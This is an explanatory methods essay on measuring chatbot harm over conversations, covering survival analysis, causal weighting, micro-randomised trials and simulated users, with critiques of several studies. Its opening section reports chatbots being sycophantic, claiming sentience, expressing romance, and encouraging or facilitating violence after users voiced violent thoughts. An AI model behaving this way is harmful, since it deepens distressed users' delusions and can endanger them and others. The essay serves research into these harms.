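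Some codes were much more reliable than others. The model's labels matched the readers' on 19 of 20 messages for whether the chatbot had expressed romantic interest, and on 19 of 20 for whether it had claimed or implied that it was sentient. They matched on only 11 of 20 for whether it had misrepresented its abilities.

More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy. The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of its messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. These figures are averages of each user's rate, which makes a large difference for some codes. Averaged this way, 9.1% of chatbot messages expressed romantic interest. But the logs contain 45,086 such messages, or roughly 23% of all chatbot messages if chatbots wrote about half of the total. Romantic interest was far more common in the conversations of the users with the most messages.

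The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in about a sixth. Only two users had five or more of these violent messages, so the fractions are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to people in general.

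### Do romantic messages prolong a conversation?

Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after either party expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied sentience. The researchers note that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

The regression behind these figures makes the first explanation hard to test. For message $t$ in a conversation with $L$ messages, it is

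$$\log(L-t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_t + \beta_2\frac{t}{L} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if the message matches the code. The last predictor, $t/L$, is the fraction of the conversation completed, which nobody can know until the conversation has ended. Since $L - t = L(1 - t/L)$, two messages at the same fraction can differ in how much is left only if their conversations differ in total length. Halfway through, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 200-message one has 100.

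$\beta_1$ therefore mostly measures whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. They would if romance took a long time to develop, even if it had no effect on when people left. Users who have long conversations may also be more inclined towards romance, and the regression doesn't separate differences between users from changes within each user. A better analysis would record whether the conversation ended soon after each message, and compare that message with those at the same turn number in the same user's other conversations.

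Because every participant had reported harm, researchers cannot use the logs to estimate how common delusional spirals are or how much any chatbot behaviour raises the risk. The chatbot claimed feelings or sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, but the study has no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm. If 95% of such users saw the same claims, the claims would be almost no evidence of risk, but if only 5% did, they would be a strong warning sign.

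Selecting users by their outcomes also affects the shape of their trajectories. If thousands of users' beliefs changed at random, most of those who ended up at an extreme would still show a rising line. The logs are still a valuable, detailed record of what severe cases contain, and researchers have since used similar logs to build DelusionEval, a test of models.

### Treating the ending as an outcome

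Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. Medical researchers developed many of them to study deaths, but the event can be a user leaving or a first message that endorses a delusion. Let $T$ be the turn at which the event occurs. The hazard is the chance that it occurs at turn $t$, given that it has not occurred before:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

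$S(t)$ is the share of conversations that get past turn $t$ without the event. If users have a 5% chance of leaving at each turn, about 60% of conversations continue past turn 10 and 13% past turn 40.

Some conversations are still going when the data end. Analysts call these censored, because they know only that the event being studied had not happened by then. Dropping these conversations, or treating them as if the event had just occurred, makes the time to the event look too short. For example, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) modelled when 36 students stopped using ChatGPT and counted all of them as having stopped at the end of their donated logs. A student who kept using ChatGPT after donating would still appear to have quit, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

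Censoring also causes bias if it is informative. Suppose the event is a first delusional message, and users who grow suspicious of the chatbot tend to leave. Standard methods assume that those who left would have faced the same risk as similar users who stayed, so these methods would overestimate how many people eventually become deluded.

The most common regression for such data is the Cox proportional hazards model:

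$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\exp(\beta X_{it})$$

The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can take any shape. Each extra point of $X$ multiplies the hazard by $e^{\beta}$, the hazard ratio. The model is called proportional hazards because it assumes this ratio is the same at turn 2 as at turn 40. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* argues that this is rarely true. When time is measured in turns, a logistic regression with one row per turn is a close substitute. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used one to model when AI agents ended a 20-step task.

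An accelerated failure time model instead lets the predictors stretch or shrink the time until the event:

$$\log T_i = \mu + \theta Z_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i$$

Each extra point of $Z$ multiplies the typical time to the event by $e^{\theta}$. A factor of 0.5 would mean the event tends to arrive in half as many turns. In its simplest form, this model uses one value of $Z$ for the whole conversation, whereas the Cox model can easily use a predictor that changes from turn to turn.

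### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied both models to failures by language models in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They asked nine language models exam-style questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then challenged the language model up to eight times, with prompts such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one were censored after round 8.

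Li and colleagues measured the semantic shift between consecutive prompts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Cumulative drift was the running total of these shifts. An abrupt shift raised the hazard of failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. However, the prompts came from eight templates, so a large shift may partly indicate a harsher kind of challenge. Surprisingly, higher cumulative drift was associated with a lower hazard and, in the accelerated failure time model, with times to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt when a conversation moves gradually, and that the protective effect is not a statistical artefact.

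The first of two reasons to doubt this is that the accelerated failure time model used summaries of drift over the whole conversation. A conversation that fails in round 2 has had only one shift between prompts, while one that lasts eight rounds has had seven. Surviving longer therefore produces more cumulative drift, even if drift has no effect on failure. Evans, Pike and colleagues (2021), in *Analytical challenges in estimating the effect of exposures*, describe the same problem in a study of hospital infections. A patient who died on day 3 could have changed wards at most three times, so a simple total would make moving wards look beneficial. To avoid this, they counted only the moves up to each day.

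The Cox model in the drift study uses a running total, which avoids that problem, and its estimates also showed cumulative drift to be protective. But survivor selection could bias those estimates. Suppose half of a model's correct answers are firm and the rest are shaky. A small shift makes the model fail on 5% of firm answers and 20% of shaky ones, and a large shift makes it fail on 10% and 60%. Some conversations have three small shifts and others have three large ones. Every surviving conversation then gets a small shift in round 4, and earlier shifts have no lasting effect.

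| First three shifts | Conversations that survive | Shaky answers among survivors | Failures in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 68% | 37% | 10.6% |
| Large | 40% | 8% | 6.2% |

Conversations with more cumulative drift now fail 41% less often in round 4 because the large shifts have already removed most of the shaky answers, not because any model has adapted. The same selection of survivors could therefore produce the protective result in the Cox model. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that this selection occurs even when researchers assign the exposure at random.

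The size of the bias depends on how common the event is and how much the hidden differences matter. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) simulated trials of a harmful treatment in which some participants had a hidden vulnerability. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, even a tenfold difference in vulnerability caused little bias. When half were vulnerable and 57% had the event, the model underestimated the treatment's overall effect by 38% on the log scale. In the drift study, 88 of the 140 conversations held back for testing (63%) ended in failure, so selection could have had a large effect. It also takes less selection to make a harmless history look protective than to make a harmful treatment look protective.

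The Cox model adjusted for subject, difficulty band and which model was answering, which removes some of the hidden differences but not those between questions in the same band. Because all nine models faced the same questions, analysts could run a stronger test by giving each question its own random effect, known in survival analysis as a frailty. If the protective association then shrank, differences between questions would explain at least part of it. For now, survivor selection is at least as plausible as adaptation. The paper also states that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift failed sooner, at a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

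### Joint models

A joint model fits a growth curve and a survival model at the same time, and links them through each person's underlying level:

$$Y_i(t) = m_i(t) + e_i(t), \qquad h_i(t) = h_0(t)\exp\bigl(\gamma W_i + \alpha\, m_i(t)\bigr)$$

$m_i(t)$ is the person's own curve without the noise in individual scores, and $W_i$ contains fixed characteristics such as age. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how the person's current level affects their chance of leaving. An ordinary growth curve will tend to overestimate the group's distress in late turns if distress keeps people talking (negative $\alpha$) and underestimate it if distress drives them away (positive $\alpha$).

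*Analyzing mHealth Engagement* (Scherer, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2017) used a joint model to study how many days a week 342 people with psychotic disorders used a phone app they were given to help manage their illness. An ordinary growth curve estimated 2.9 days a week after six months. The joint model estimated 1.8, because it accounted for the fact that people who used the app less were more likely to drop out. Each extra day of use per week was associated with a 23% lower risk of dropping out.

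The lower figure is more believable, but it depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, because the model extrapolates what people would have done after they left from the pattern before they left. Scherer and colleagues also counted everyone with less than six months of data as having dropped out, including people whose participation ended because the project did. Treating those people as censored would have been more accurate.

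A joint model also estimates what the average would be if nobody left. Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman (2017), in *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death*, call this inference about an "immortal cohort". In their study of Swedish twins aged 80 and over, lung function fell faster in a growth model than in the average among people still taking part. The model had in effect filled in values for people who had died. Wen and colleagues recommend estimating the average among those still alive at each visit, and giving extra weight to participants who resemble those who dropped out but are still alive.

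Leaving a chat is more like dropping out of a study than dying during it, because the person's mood and beliefs continue after they leave. Weighting can help here too. If a user with a given history had a 25% chance of reaching turn 40, their message at turn 40 counts four times, to represent them and three similar users who left. This fails in the opening example because no user who scored 0.2 stayed past turn 10, so nobody remains to represent those who left.

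The most reliable solution is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on how long the user keeps talking. Researchers could ask every user about their distress a week after the conversation began, whether it lasted three turns or three hundred. Some people won't answer, but researchers will at least know who is missing and how their conversations went.

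## How can the assistant's influence be told apart from the user's own course?

If distress rises fastest among the users who get the most sympathy from a chatbot, a growth curve can't show whether the sympathy caused the rise. The user's state shapes each reply, and each reply may shape the user's next state. *C3T* (2026), which concerns conversations on social media, lists users' hidden ideology, outside events and the earlier discussion as other influences on replies.

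The assistant's influence is the difference between how a user fared and how the same user would have fared with different replies. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers have to estimate the missing one from other users or from the same user at other times. Cross-lagged models estimate how the user and the assistant influence each other, but they don't solve this problem if a changing condition, such as distress, affects both the user and the assistant's replies.

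### Which effect?

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Fresh and Shin define several for conversations. In the table, $Y_i(\cdot)$ is the outcome user $i$ would have under the condition in brackets, and each estimand is the average difference across users. The last column shows whether randomly assigning people to assistants is enough to estimate each one.

| Effect of | Difference | Question about a reassuring chatbot | Is random assignment enough? |
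|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | $Y_i(z) - Y_i(z')$ | What if people get the reassuring assistant instead of the neutral one? | Yes |
| Policy | $Y_i(\pi) - Y_i(\pi')$ | What if one set of rules governs every reply instead of another? | Yes, if the rules stay fixed |
| One message | $Y_i(h,a) - Y_i(h,a')$ | After the same conversation so far, what if the next reply is reassuring instead of neutral? | No |
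| A feature | $Y_i(d) - Y_i(d')$ | What if the whole conversation is more reassuring? | No |
| Cumulative dose | $Y_i(e) - Y_i(e')$ | What if a user gets 20 reassuring replies instead of five? | No |

Random assignment works for the first two because chance decides who gets which assistant, so the two groups would have followed the same course on average if they had used the same one. For the policy effect, the assistant must also follow the same rules for everyone in its group. Fresh and Shin note that this condition fails if the system learns from other participants' conversations or changes during the study.

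Random assignment determines which assistant people get, but not how their conversations go afterward. Anxious users tend to seek more reassurance, so within the reassuring assistant's group, comparing people who got 20 reassuring replies with people who got five would partly compare anxious users with calmer ones.

A single message is also hard to study because its meaning depends on what came before. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a series of dismissive replies. Messages also differ in several ways at once. Reassuring replies may be longer and more personal than neutral ones, so even if researchers chose every reply at random, they couldn't be sure that reassurance caused any effect they found.

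An assignment effect measured after a month already includes any harm that has accumulated, even though the dose effect may sound closer to cumulative harm. A developer choosing between two assistants therefore needs only the assignment effect, while the dose effect matters to someone who wants to know what to change.

Random assignment can help researchers estimate the effect of dose if they treat it as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the dose. Suppose the reassuring assistant gives people 12 more reassuring replies on average than the neutral one and raises final distress by 0.6 points. Dividing 0.6 by 12 gives an estimate of 0.05 points per reply. This estimate is valid only if the assistant affects distress through reassurance alone, which is doubtful if it also keeps people talking for longer. It also requires that nobody gets fewer reassuring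 replies from the reassuring assistant than they would have from the neutral one. Even then, the estimate describes only the users whose dose the assignment changed.

### Reassurance over two turns

When nobody has randomised the replies, distress is a time-varying confounder, a changing condition that affects both the assistant's next reply and the later outcome. In an invented example, 2,000 equally distressed users start a conversation. The assistant's first reply reassures a random half of them. Its second reply reassures 80% of users who are still distressed and 20% of those who have calmed down. Everyone then rates their distress from 0 to 10.

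| First reply | State after it | Second reply | Users | Average final distress | Weight | Weighted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Distressed | Neutral | 120 | 6 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Neutral | Distressed | Reassuring | 480 | 5 | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| Neutral | Calm | Neutral | 320 | 2 | 2.5 | 800 |
| Neutral | Calm | Reassuring | 80 | 1 | 10 | 800 |
| Reassuring | Distressed | Neutral | 80 | 6 | 10 | 800 |
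| Reassuring | Distressed | Reassuring | 320 | 5 | 2.5 | 800 |
| Reassuring | Calm | Neutral | 480 | 2 | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| Reassuring | Calm | Reassuring | 120 | 1 | 10 | 1,200 |

A reassuring first reply cuts the share of users who are still distressed from 60% to 40%, and a reassuring second reply lowers final distress by one point whether or not the user is still distressed. Average final distress would have been 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 if the assistant had never reassured anyone and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 if it always had, a difference of 1.8 points.

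The assistant gave a second reassuring reply mostly to users who were still upset, so a simple comparison gives the opposite answer. Users who got two reassuring replies had an average distress score of 3.9, while those who got none averaged 3.1, which makes reassurance seem to raise distress by 0.8 points.

Leaving distress out of the analysis gives the effect the wrong sign, so researchers ordinarily adjust for it by comparing users who were in the same state before the second reply. This gives a benefit of only 1.0 point because it estimates the second reply's effect correctly but misses the first reply's effect, which came from calming people down. As *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* explains, ordinary adjustment blocks the part of an effect that runs through the time-varying confounder, which here is distress.

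Adjustment can also create a false effect. Suppose half of the users have a hidden vulnerability. After a neutral first reply, 90% of vulnerable users and 30% of the others stay distressed. After a reassuring one, 70% and 10% do. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%. But someone who stays distressed despite being reassured is especially likely to be vulnerable:

| First reply | Vulnerable share of distressed users | Vulnerable share of calm users |
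|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 12.5% |
| Reassuring | 87.5% | 25% |

If vulnerability also adds four points to final distress, a reassuring first reply will appear in the adjusted analysis to add half a point of distress in both states, even though the reply harmed nobody.

### Weighting by the chance of each reply

A marginal structural model describes the average outcome that would follow each possible sequence of replies. For two turns, with $a_t = 1$ for reassurance and 0 for a neutral reply, it could be

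$$E[Y(a_1, a_2)] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \beta_2 a_2$$

Distress doesn't appear in this equation. Researchers deal with it in a separate step, by weighting each user by one over the probability of the replies they actually got:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(A_{i1})\,P(A_{i2} \mid A_{i1}, D_i)}$$

User $i$ receives replies $A_{i1}$ and $A_{i2}$, and $D_i$ is the user's state between them. A distressed user had a 50% chance of getting the first reply they got and a 20% chance of then getting a neutral one, so distressed users who got a neutral second reply have a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. They represent similar users whom the assistant reassured.

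The last column of the table shows the weighted numbers. Among users with the same first reply, equal numbers of distressed people now get each kind of second reply, so distress no longer predicts the second reply. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* calls such a reweighted group a pseudopopulation. Its averages, 4.4 with no reassurance and 2.6 with two reassuring replies, are correct. The model's coefficients are $\beta_0 = 4.4$, $\beta_1 = -0.8$ and $\beta_2 = -1.0$. Weighting also avoids the false effect that hidden vulnerability can create, as long as vulnerability affects the replies only through measured distress.

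A 40-turn conversation has more than a trillion possible sequences of reassuring and neutral replies, so researchers have to simplify. The most common shortcut is to count the reassuring replies:

$$E[Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

This estimates a dose effect but assumes that every reassuring reply has the same effect, whenever it comes. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) describes an invented cohort of 15,000 people in which exposure at the first time point lowers risk by 14 percentage points and exposure at the second lowers it by 4. A model that forces the two effects to be equal estimates a 9-point reduction for each. In a chat study, the same assumption would hide an effect that grew during the conversation.

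Weights also multiply from turn to turn, so a few users can end up dominating the analysis. Stabilised weights, which *Investigating the causal effect of socioeconomic status on quality of care* uses, reduce this problem. A simple version is

$$SW_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(A_{it} \mid A_{i1},\dots,A_{i,t-1})}{P(A_{it} \mid A_{i1},\dots,A_{i,t-1}, D_{i1},\dots,D_{it})}$$

where $D_{it}$ is now the user's state just before reply $t$. Even these weights struggle with long conversations. Suppose each message has a 50% chance of being distressed, whatever came before, and the assistant reassures 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones. After ten turns, 10,000 conversations would carry about as much information as 115 equally weighted ones. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but lets some of the confounding back in.

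### What the weights assume

Weighting assumes that researchers have measured every common cause of the replies and the later outcome. This is hard to defend in medicine, where a doctor may notice things that never reach the patient's records. It is easier to defend for a language model, which responds only to an input made up of the conversation, any stored memories and its instructions. A user's bereavement, for example, can affect the reply only if it changes something in that input.

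Fresh and Shin argue that hidden traits can bias comparisons even between users with the same conversation history. But in their set-up, the assistant draws its reply from probabilities that depend only on the history. If researchers have the complete history and everyone uses the same assistant, a hidden trait can affect the reply only through that history. The bias they describe would arise if the log left out memories that the assistant used, or if different kinds of users had different versions of the assistant.

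No two long conversations are identical, so researchers compare users whose conversations have similar summaries, such as the same distress score. Anything the summary omits can still cause confounding. For example, a user who mentions a funeral in a flat tone may get a low distress score but a very sympathetic reply.

Developers could estimate the probability of a reassuring reply by giving the same model version the same input 200 times. If 160 of the replies were reassuring, the probability would be about 80%. They wouldn't have to guess which parts of the conversation affected the reply. Outside researchers rarely have the exact model, settings and stored memories this requires.

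The second assumption, called positivity, is that every kind of reply is possible in every state. An assistant that always agrees violates it. If users with a false belief never met disagreement, the log contains no evidence of how such users respond to it, however many conversations it holds. An assistant that disagrees 2% of the time barely satisfies the assumption, and each disagreement gets a weight of 50. Logs therefore provide less evidence about the effects of sycophancy when the assistant is more consistently sycophantic. Ordinary regression may still produce an estimate by extrapolating from users in other states, without any warning that the relevant comparison is missing.

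The model for the reply probabilities also has to be right. Shinozaki and Suzuki reran their example with a reply model that included the right variables but left out an interaction between them. The estimated benefit of the first exposure fell from 14 percentage points to 12.

### Randomising each reply

Researchers can satisfy both assumptions by letting chance choose the style of each reply, with probabilities they set themselves. This is a micro-randomised trial, a design from research on health apps, and it usually estimates the causal excursion effect:

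$$E\left[Y_{i,t+1}(A_{i1},\dots,A_{i,t-1},1) - Y_{i,t+1}(A_{i1},\dots,A_{i,t-1},0)\right]$$

This is the average change in the user's next score if reply $t$ is reassuring instead of neutral, whatever replies came before it. The message effect is averaged over many histories, so researchers don't need to find two identical conversations.

Because each person provides several comparisons, even a small study can detect a large effect. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, a median of seven times per student. Students found AI feedback most useful when they also reflected on particular things they had said. They rated this combination 1.29 points higher on a 7-point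 scale than general reflection without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29).

Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, so the comparison would no longer be fully random if the activity influenced whether they gave a rating. The choice of outcome also mattered, because the activity that students rated highest was followed by less use of strong questions in their next session.

*Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 373 adults. Each day for 60 days, the trial randomly assigned each person to get one of six kinds of supportive text message or none, and they rated their mood from 1 to 9 three hours later. The average effects were between 0.01 and 0.05 points, and none was statistically significant. The confidence intervals rule out average benefits of more than about 0.16 points.

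Mood rose during the first two weeks and then levelled off, but the daily randomisation can't show whether the messages caused the rise, because everyone received them on most days. The wider trial of 1,121 people included a group that got no supportive messages. Depression symptoms fell by 25% overall, with no significant difference between the groups. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect the course people were already on, or the effect of rating their mood every day.

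This is a serious limitation for research on cumulative harm. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing between trial designs, recommends micro-randomised trials for short-term effects, such as those within the next three hours. In the earlier example of a false belief, a trial that measured confidence only at the next turn would find the same half-point effect whether or not that effect later faded.

Detecting the effect would also take a lot of data. If other influences make confidence vary by about 10 points from turn to turn, it would take roughly 12,500 randomised replies, or 310 conversations of 40 turns, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect.

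Researchers can test whether effects last by tracking the effects of each randomised reply over several later turns or by keeping a style in place for longer. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly reassigned participants every day among five message-writing systems, some of which used language models. One day's messages may still affect how someone responds the next day. For effects over weeks or months, *MCMTC* recommends sequential multiple assignment trials, which randomise people only a few times. A chat study could assign each user a reassuring or neutral assistant for a month and then randomise them again.

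Results from an assistant that switches style at random also may not apply to ordinary assistants, because reassurance may have a different effect after a mixture of warm and neutral replies than after 30 warm ones in a row. Researchers will also need to exclude some turns for safety, since it would be wrong to randomize how an assistant responds to someone in danger. The results then apply only to the remaining turns, and the most serious harm may happen at the excluded ones.

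Assigning each person to one assistant for the whole study avoids these problems and measures the accumulated effect directly. This design loses the turn-by-turn detail, and it needs more people because each contributes only one comparison.

### Model updates as natural experiments

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes how company decisions, such as silent model updates and new paywalls, can reshape a user's relationship with a chatbot without the user knowing why. Researchers can treat an update as a natural experiment because the user's distress didn't cause it.

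Comparing users before and after the update isn't enough, since they may have been changing anyway. Researchers can use people whose assistant stayed the same to estimate that change, as in this invented example:

| Users | Distress before the update | Distress after the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant updated | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Assistant unchanged | 2.8 | 3.1 | +0.3 |

The difference between the two changes, 0.3 points, is the estimated effect of the update. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved in parallel during the preceding months, though this doesn't guarantee that they would have kept doing so.

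An update usually changes many things at once, so the estimate wouldn't isolate the effect of reassurance or agreement. Some users may leave in protest, which changes who is in the group. Others may write about missing the old version, and their distress may come from losing a familiar companion rather than from the new version's behaviour. The best case is a gradual rollout in which the company gives users the update in random order, which is as good as a randomised trial until everyone has it.

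### Negative controls

Outcomes that a conversation shouldn't change, such as the user's estimated age, are one kind of negative control. To test weights, researchers could use a distress rating from before the conversation, which no reply can have changed, and leave it out when calculating the weights. If users the assistant reassured still have higher ratings than other users after weighting, the weights haven't removed all the earlier differences between the groups.

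The assistant's next reply would be a poor control. It can't affect a message the user has already sent, but the assistant writes it in response to that message, so the two would be related even without hidden confounding.

A better option is to compare the reply the user saw with one they never saw. Researchers with access to the model could generate a second reply from the same input, score both replies for reassurance, and put both scores into one regression of the user's next distress score. The unseen reply came from the same history but couldn't have influenced the user. If the coefficient is 0.5 for the seen reply and 0.3 for the unseen one, the shared history probably accounts for 0.3, leaving 0.2 as the estimated effect. This assumes the relationships are roughly linear.

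### Can a causal graph remove a hidden confounder?

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method for removing confounding from emotional trajectories. GPT-4o played users in 118 distressing situations, and each of 18 language models chatted with it for 40 turns in every situation. Another model scored the user's emotion at each turn. The method aims to remove from these scores the effects of unobserved influences, such as personality, that affect a user's mood at both the previous and the current turn.

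They drew a causal graph in which the previous mood, $S_{t-1}$, affects an "internal thought", $I$, which in turn affects the current mood, $S_t$. Their derivation resembles the front-door formula, a known method for removing unobserved confounders. Leaving out the conversation history, the formula is

$$P(S_t \mid do(S_{t-1})) = \sum_{I} P(I \mid S_{t-1}) \sum_{S'} P(S_t \mid I, S')\,P(S')$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the current mood if someone could set the previous mood directly. $S'$ runs over all previous moods a user might have had.

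This formula can work only if researchers measure the thought, the previous mood affects the current one only through that thought, and the hidden confounder doesn't affect the thought. The last condition is hard to believe here, because personality and past experience affect what people think. Nobody measured the thought either, so the conversation text stands in for it.

Tan and colleagues also assume that the previous mood and the conversation history completely determine the thought. But their method needs to compare cases where the same thought followed different moods, and those cases may not exist if each mood leads to only one thought in a given conversation. An assistant that always agrees creates the same positivity problem.

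The software draws the user's previous mood from an assumed curve that starts negative and fades towards neutral as the conversation goes on. It doesn't estimate the formula from data. It gives the scoring model a description of that mood, such as "a somewhat negative emotion", repeats this eight times per message and averages the scores. This can't remove the effect of personality, because personality has already influenced the words the model is scoring. It could also create a false recovery, since the scoring model gets a more neutral hint at later turns. Scoring the same conversations with a flat curve would show how much the hint affects the scores.

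The researchers cite improved agreement with human labels of positive and negative emotion as evidence for the adjustment. The gains in four comparisons ranged from 0.24 percentage points, or two more correct labels out of 836, to 2.74 points. Better agreement with human labels doesn't show that the method removed a confounder.

Even a perfect version of the formula would describe how one mood affects the next, not how the assistant affects the user. The experiment already provided a better way to measure the assistant's effect, because every assistant faced the same 118 situations. Apart from scoring errors and chance, differences in the simulated users' average scores therefore estimate the effect of swapping one assistant for another.

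### How much could a hidden life event explain?

Logs rarely record everything that happens to a user, so researchers should calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Fresh and Shin give a general formula for the bias in a comparison of two messages. If the hidden influence is an event that raises the outcome by $\delta$ points whatever the assistant says, their formula reduces to

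$$\text{bias} = \delta\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of reassured users who had the event, and $p_0$ is the share among other users with the same measured history. Suppose a weighted analysis finds that reassurance raises distress by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.0), and the hidden event is losing a job. The table shows the estimate after subtracting the bias.

| Effect of job loss on distress | 10 points more common among reassured users | 20 points more common | 30 points more common |
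|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 points | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 points | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

If losing a job adds two points of distress, job loss would have to be 30 percentage points more common among reassured users to explain the whole estimate of 0.6. A gap of 10 percentage points would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero. Hidden events can also make the estimate too low. If job losses were more common among the users who were not reassured, the true effect would be larger than 0.6.

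Researchers can judge which gaps are plausible by using events that the log does record. For example, they could leave known bereavements out of the weights and see how far the estimate moves. If it moves by 0.1 points, a hidden event would need to cause about six times as much bias to explain the result.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a common summary is the E-value. If reassured users have $RR$ times the risk of a crisis, the E-value is

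$$RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

If reassurance from the assistant is associated with a doubled risk of crisis, the E-value is about 3.4. A hidden event, such as a job loss, could fully explain the doubling only if it was associated with both reassurance and crisis by risk ratios of about 3.4, or if one association was weaker and the other stronger. A study that randomly assigns people to assistants doesn't need this calculation for the effect of assignment, because job losses should be about equally common in both groups and the confidence interval already allows for chance differences.

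## What can simulated users and fixed histories show?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the human side of a conversation. It can start the same conversation with two different assistants, which a person can't. Researchers can also take an existing conversation, change one part of it and see how the assistant's next reply differs. Both methods give researchers control they don't have with chat logs, but neither shows how a person responds.

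### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

*AI Psychosis*, the study that introduced DelusionScore, based its simulated users on two groups of Reddit users. Each person in the "Treatment" group had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The "Control" group posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering, and never in the mental health communities. The names are misleading because nobody received a treatment. One version of the paper reports 1,598 Treatment users and 9,588 conversations, while the latest reports 1,166 users and 3,500 conversations.

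The researchers matched the groups on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a user belongs to the Treatment group given how much they post and how they write. They sorted users with similar scores into seven strata, dropped one with only eight Control users, and compared Treatment and Control users within each of the other six. Matching reduced the average difference between the groups' characteristics from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations.

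GPT-5-nano played each user, given five of that person's posts and an instruction to reply in their style in one to three sentences. It then talked with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns. The simulated users' word use correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with that of the people they imitated, and at 0.61 to 0.70 with that of random people in the same stratum. The simulations therefore reproduced some personal style, but this is no evidence that their stated opinions would change as those people's would.

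DelusionScore is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a message is delusion-related. The researchers trained the classifier on Reddit posts from the two sets of communities, and it reached 93% accuracy on posts it had not seen. But when two people judged whether each of 100 posts was delusional, their answers matched the type of community only 80% of the time. This supports the earlier concern that the score partly reflects the communities' favourite topics. The classifier was 76% accurate on 100 messages that people had rated.

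The paper's examples show that the score can be rough. A Control user's remark about someone's large paycheck scored 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.42 for a Treatment user who kept imagining a life that felt more real than this one.

### Do the reported slopes add up?

Scores rose in the Treatment conversations and fell in the Control ones. A straight line passes through the mean score at the middle of the conversation, so the reported means and slopes imply where each line starts and ends:

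| Group and assistant | Mean score | Slope per turn | Line over 34 user messages | Line over 17 user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.40 to 1.10 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Treatment, Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.42 to 1.02 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| Treatment, Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.41 to 1.07 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Control, GPT-5 | 0.37 | −0.013 | 0.58 to 0.16 | 0.47 to 0.27 |

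If each conversation had 34 user messages, all three Treatment lines would end above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The Control line would also start above the Treatment lines, although the paper reports that the two groups' curves stay clearly separated. "34 turns" most likely means 34 messages, 17 from each party. The paper's example conversations have 17 user messages each, and lines of that length stay between 0 and 1. The total rise with GPT-5 would then be about 0.34 instead of 0.69. Alternatively, the scores may climb quickly and then flatten, in which case a single slope describes them poorly.

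Matching also has a surprisingly large effect on the results. Without it, the Treatment slopes were −0.001 with GPT-5, +0.014 with Llama-8B and +0.004 with Qwen-8B, so the rise with GPT-5 appears only after matching. Matching changes which Control users serve as the comparison, but it shouldn't change the Treatment users' own slope much unless it drops many of them or gives some strata more weight.

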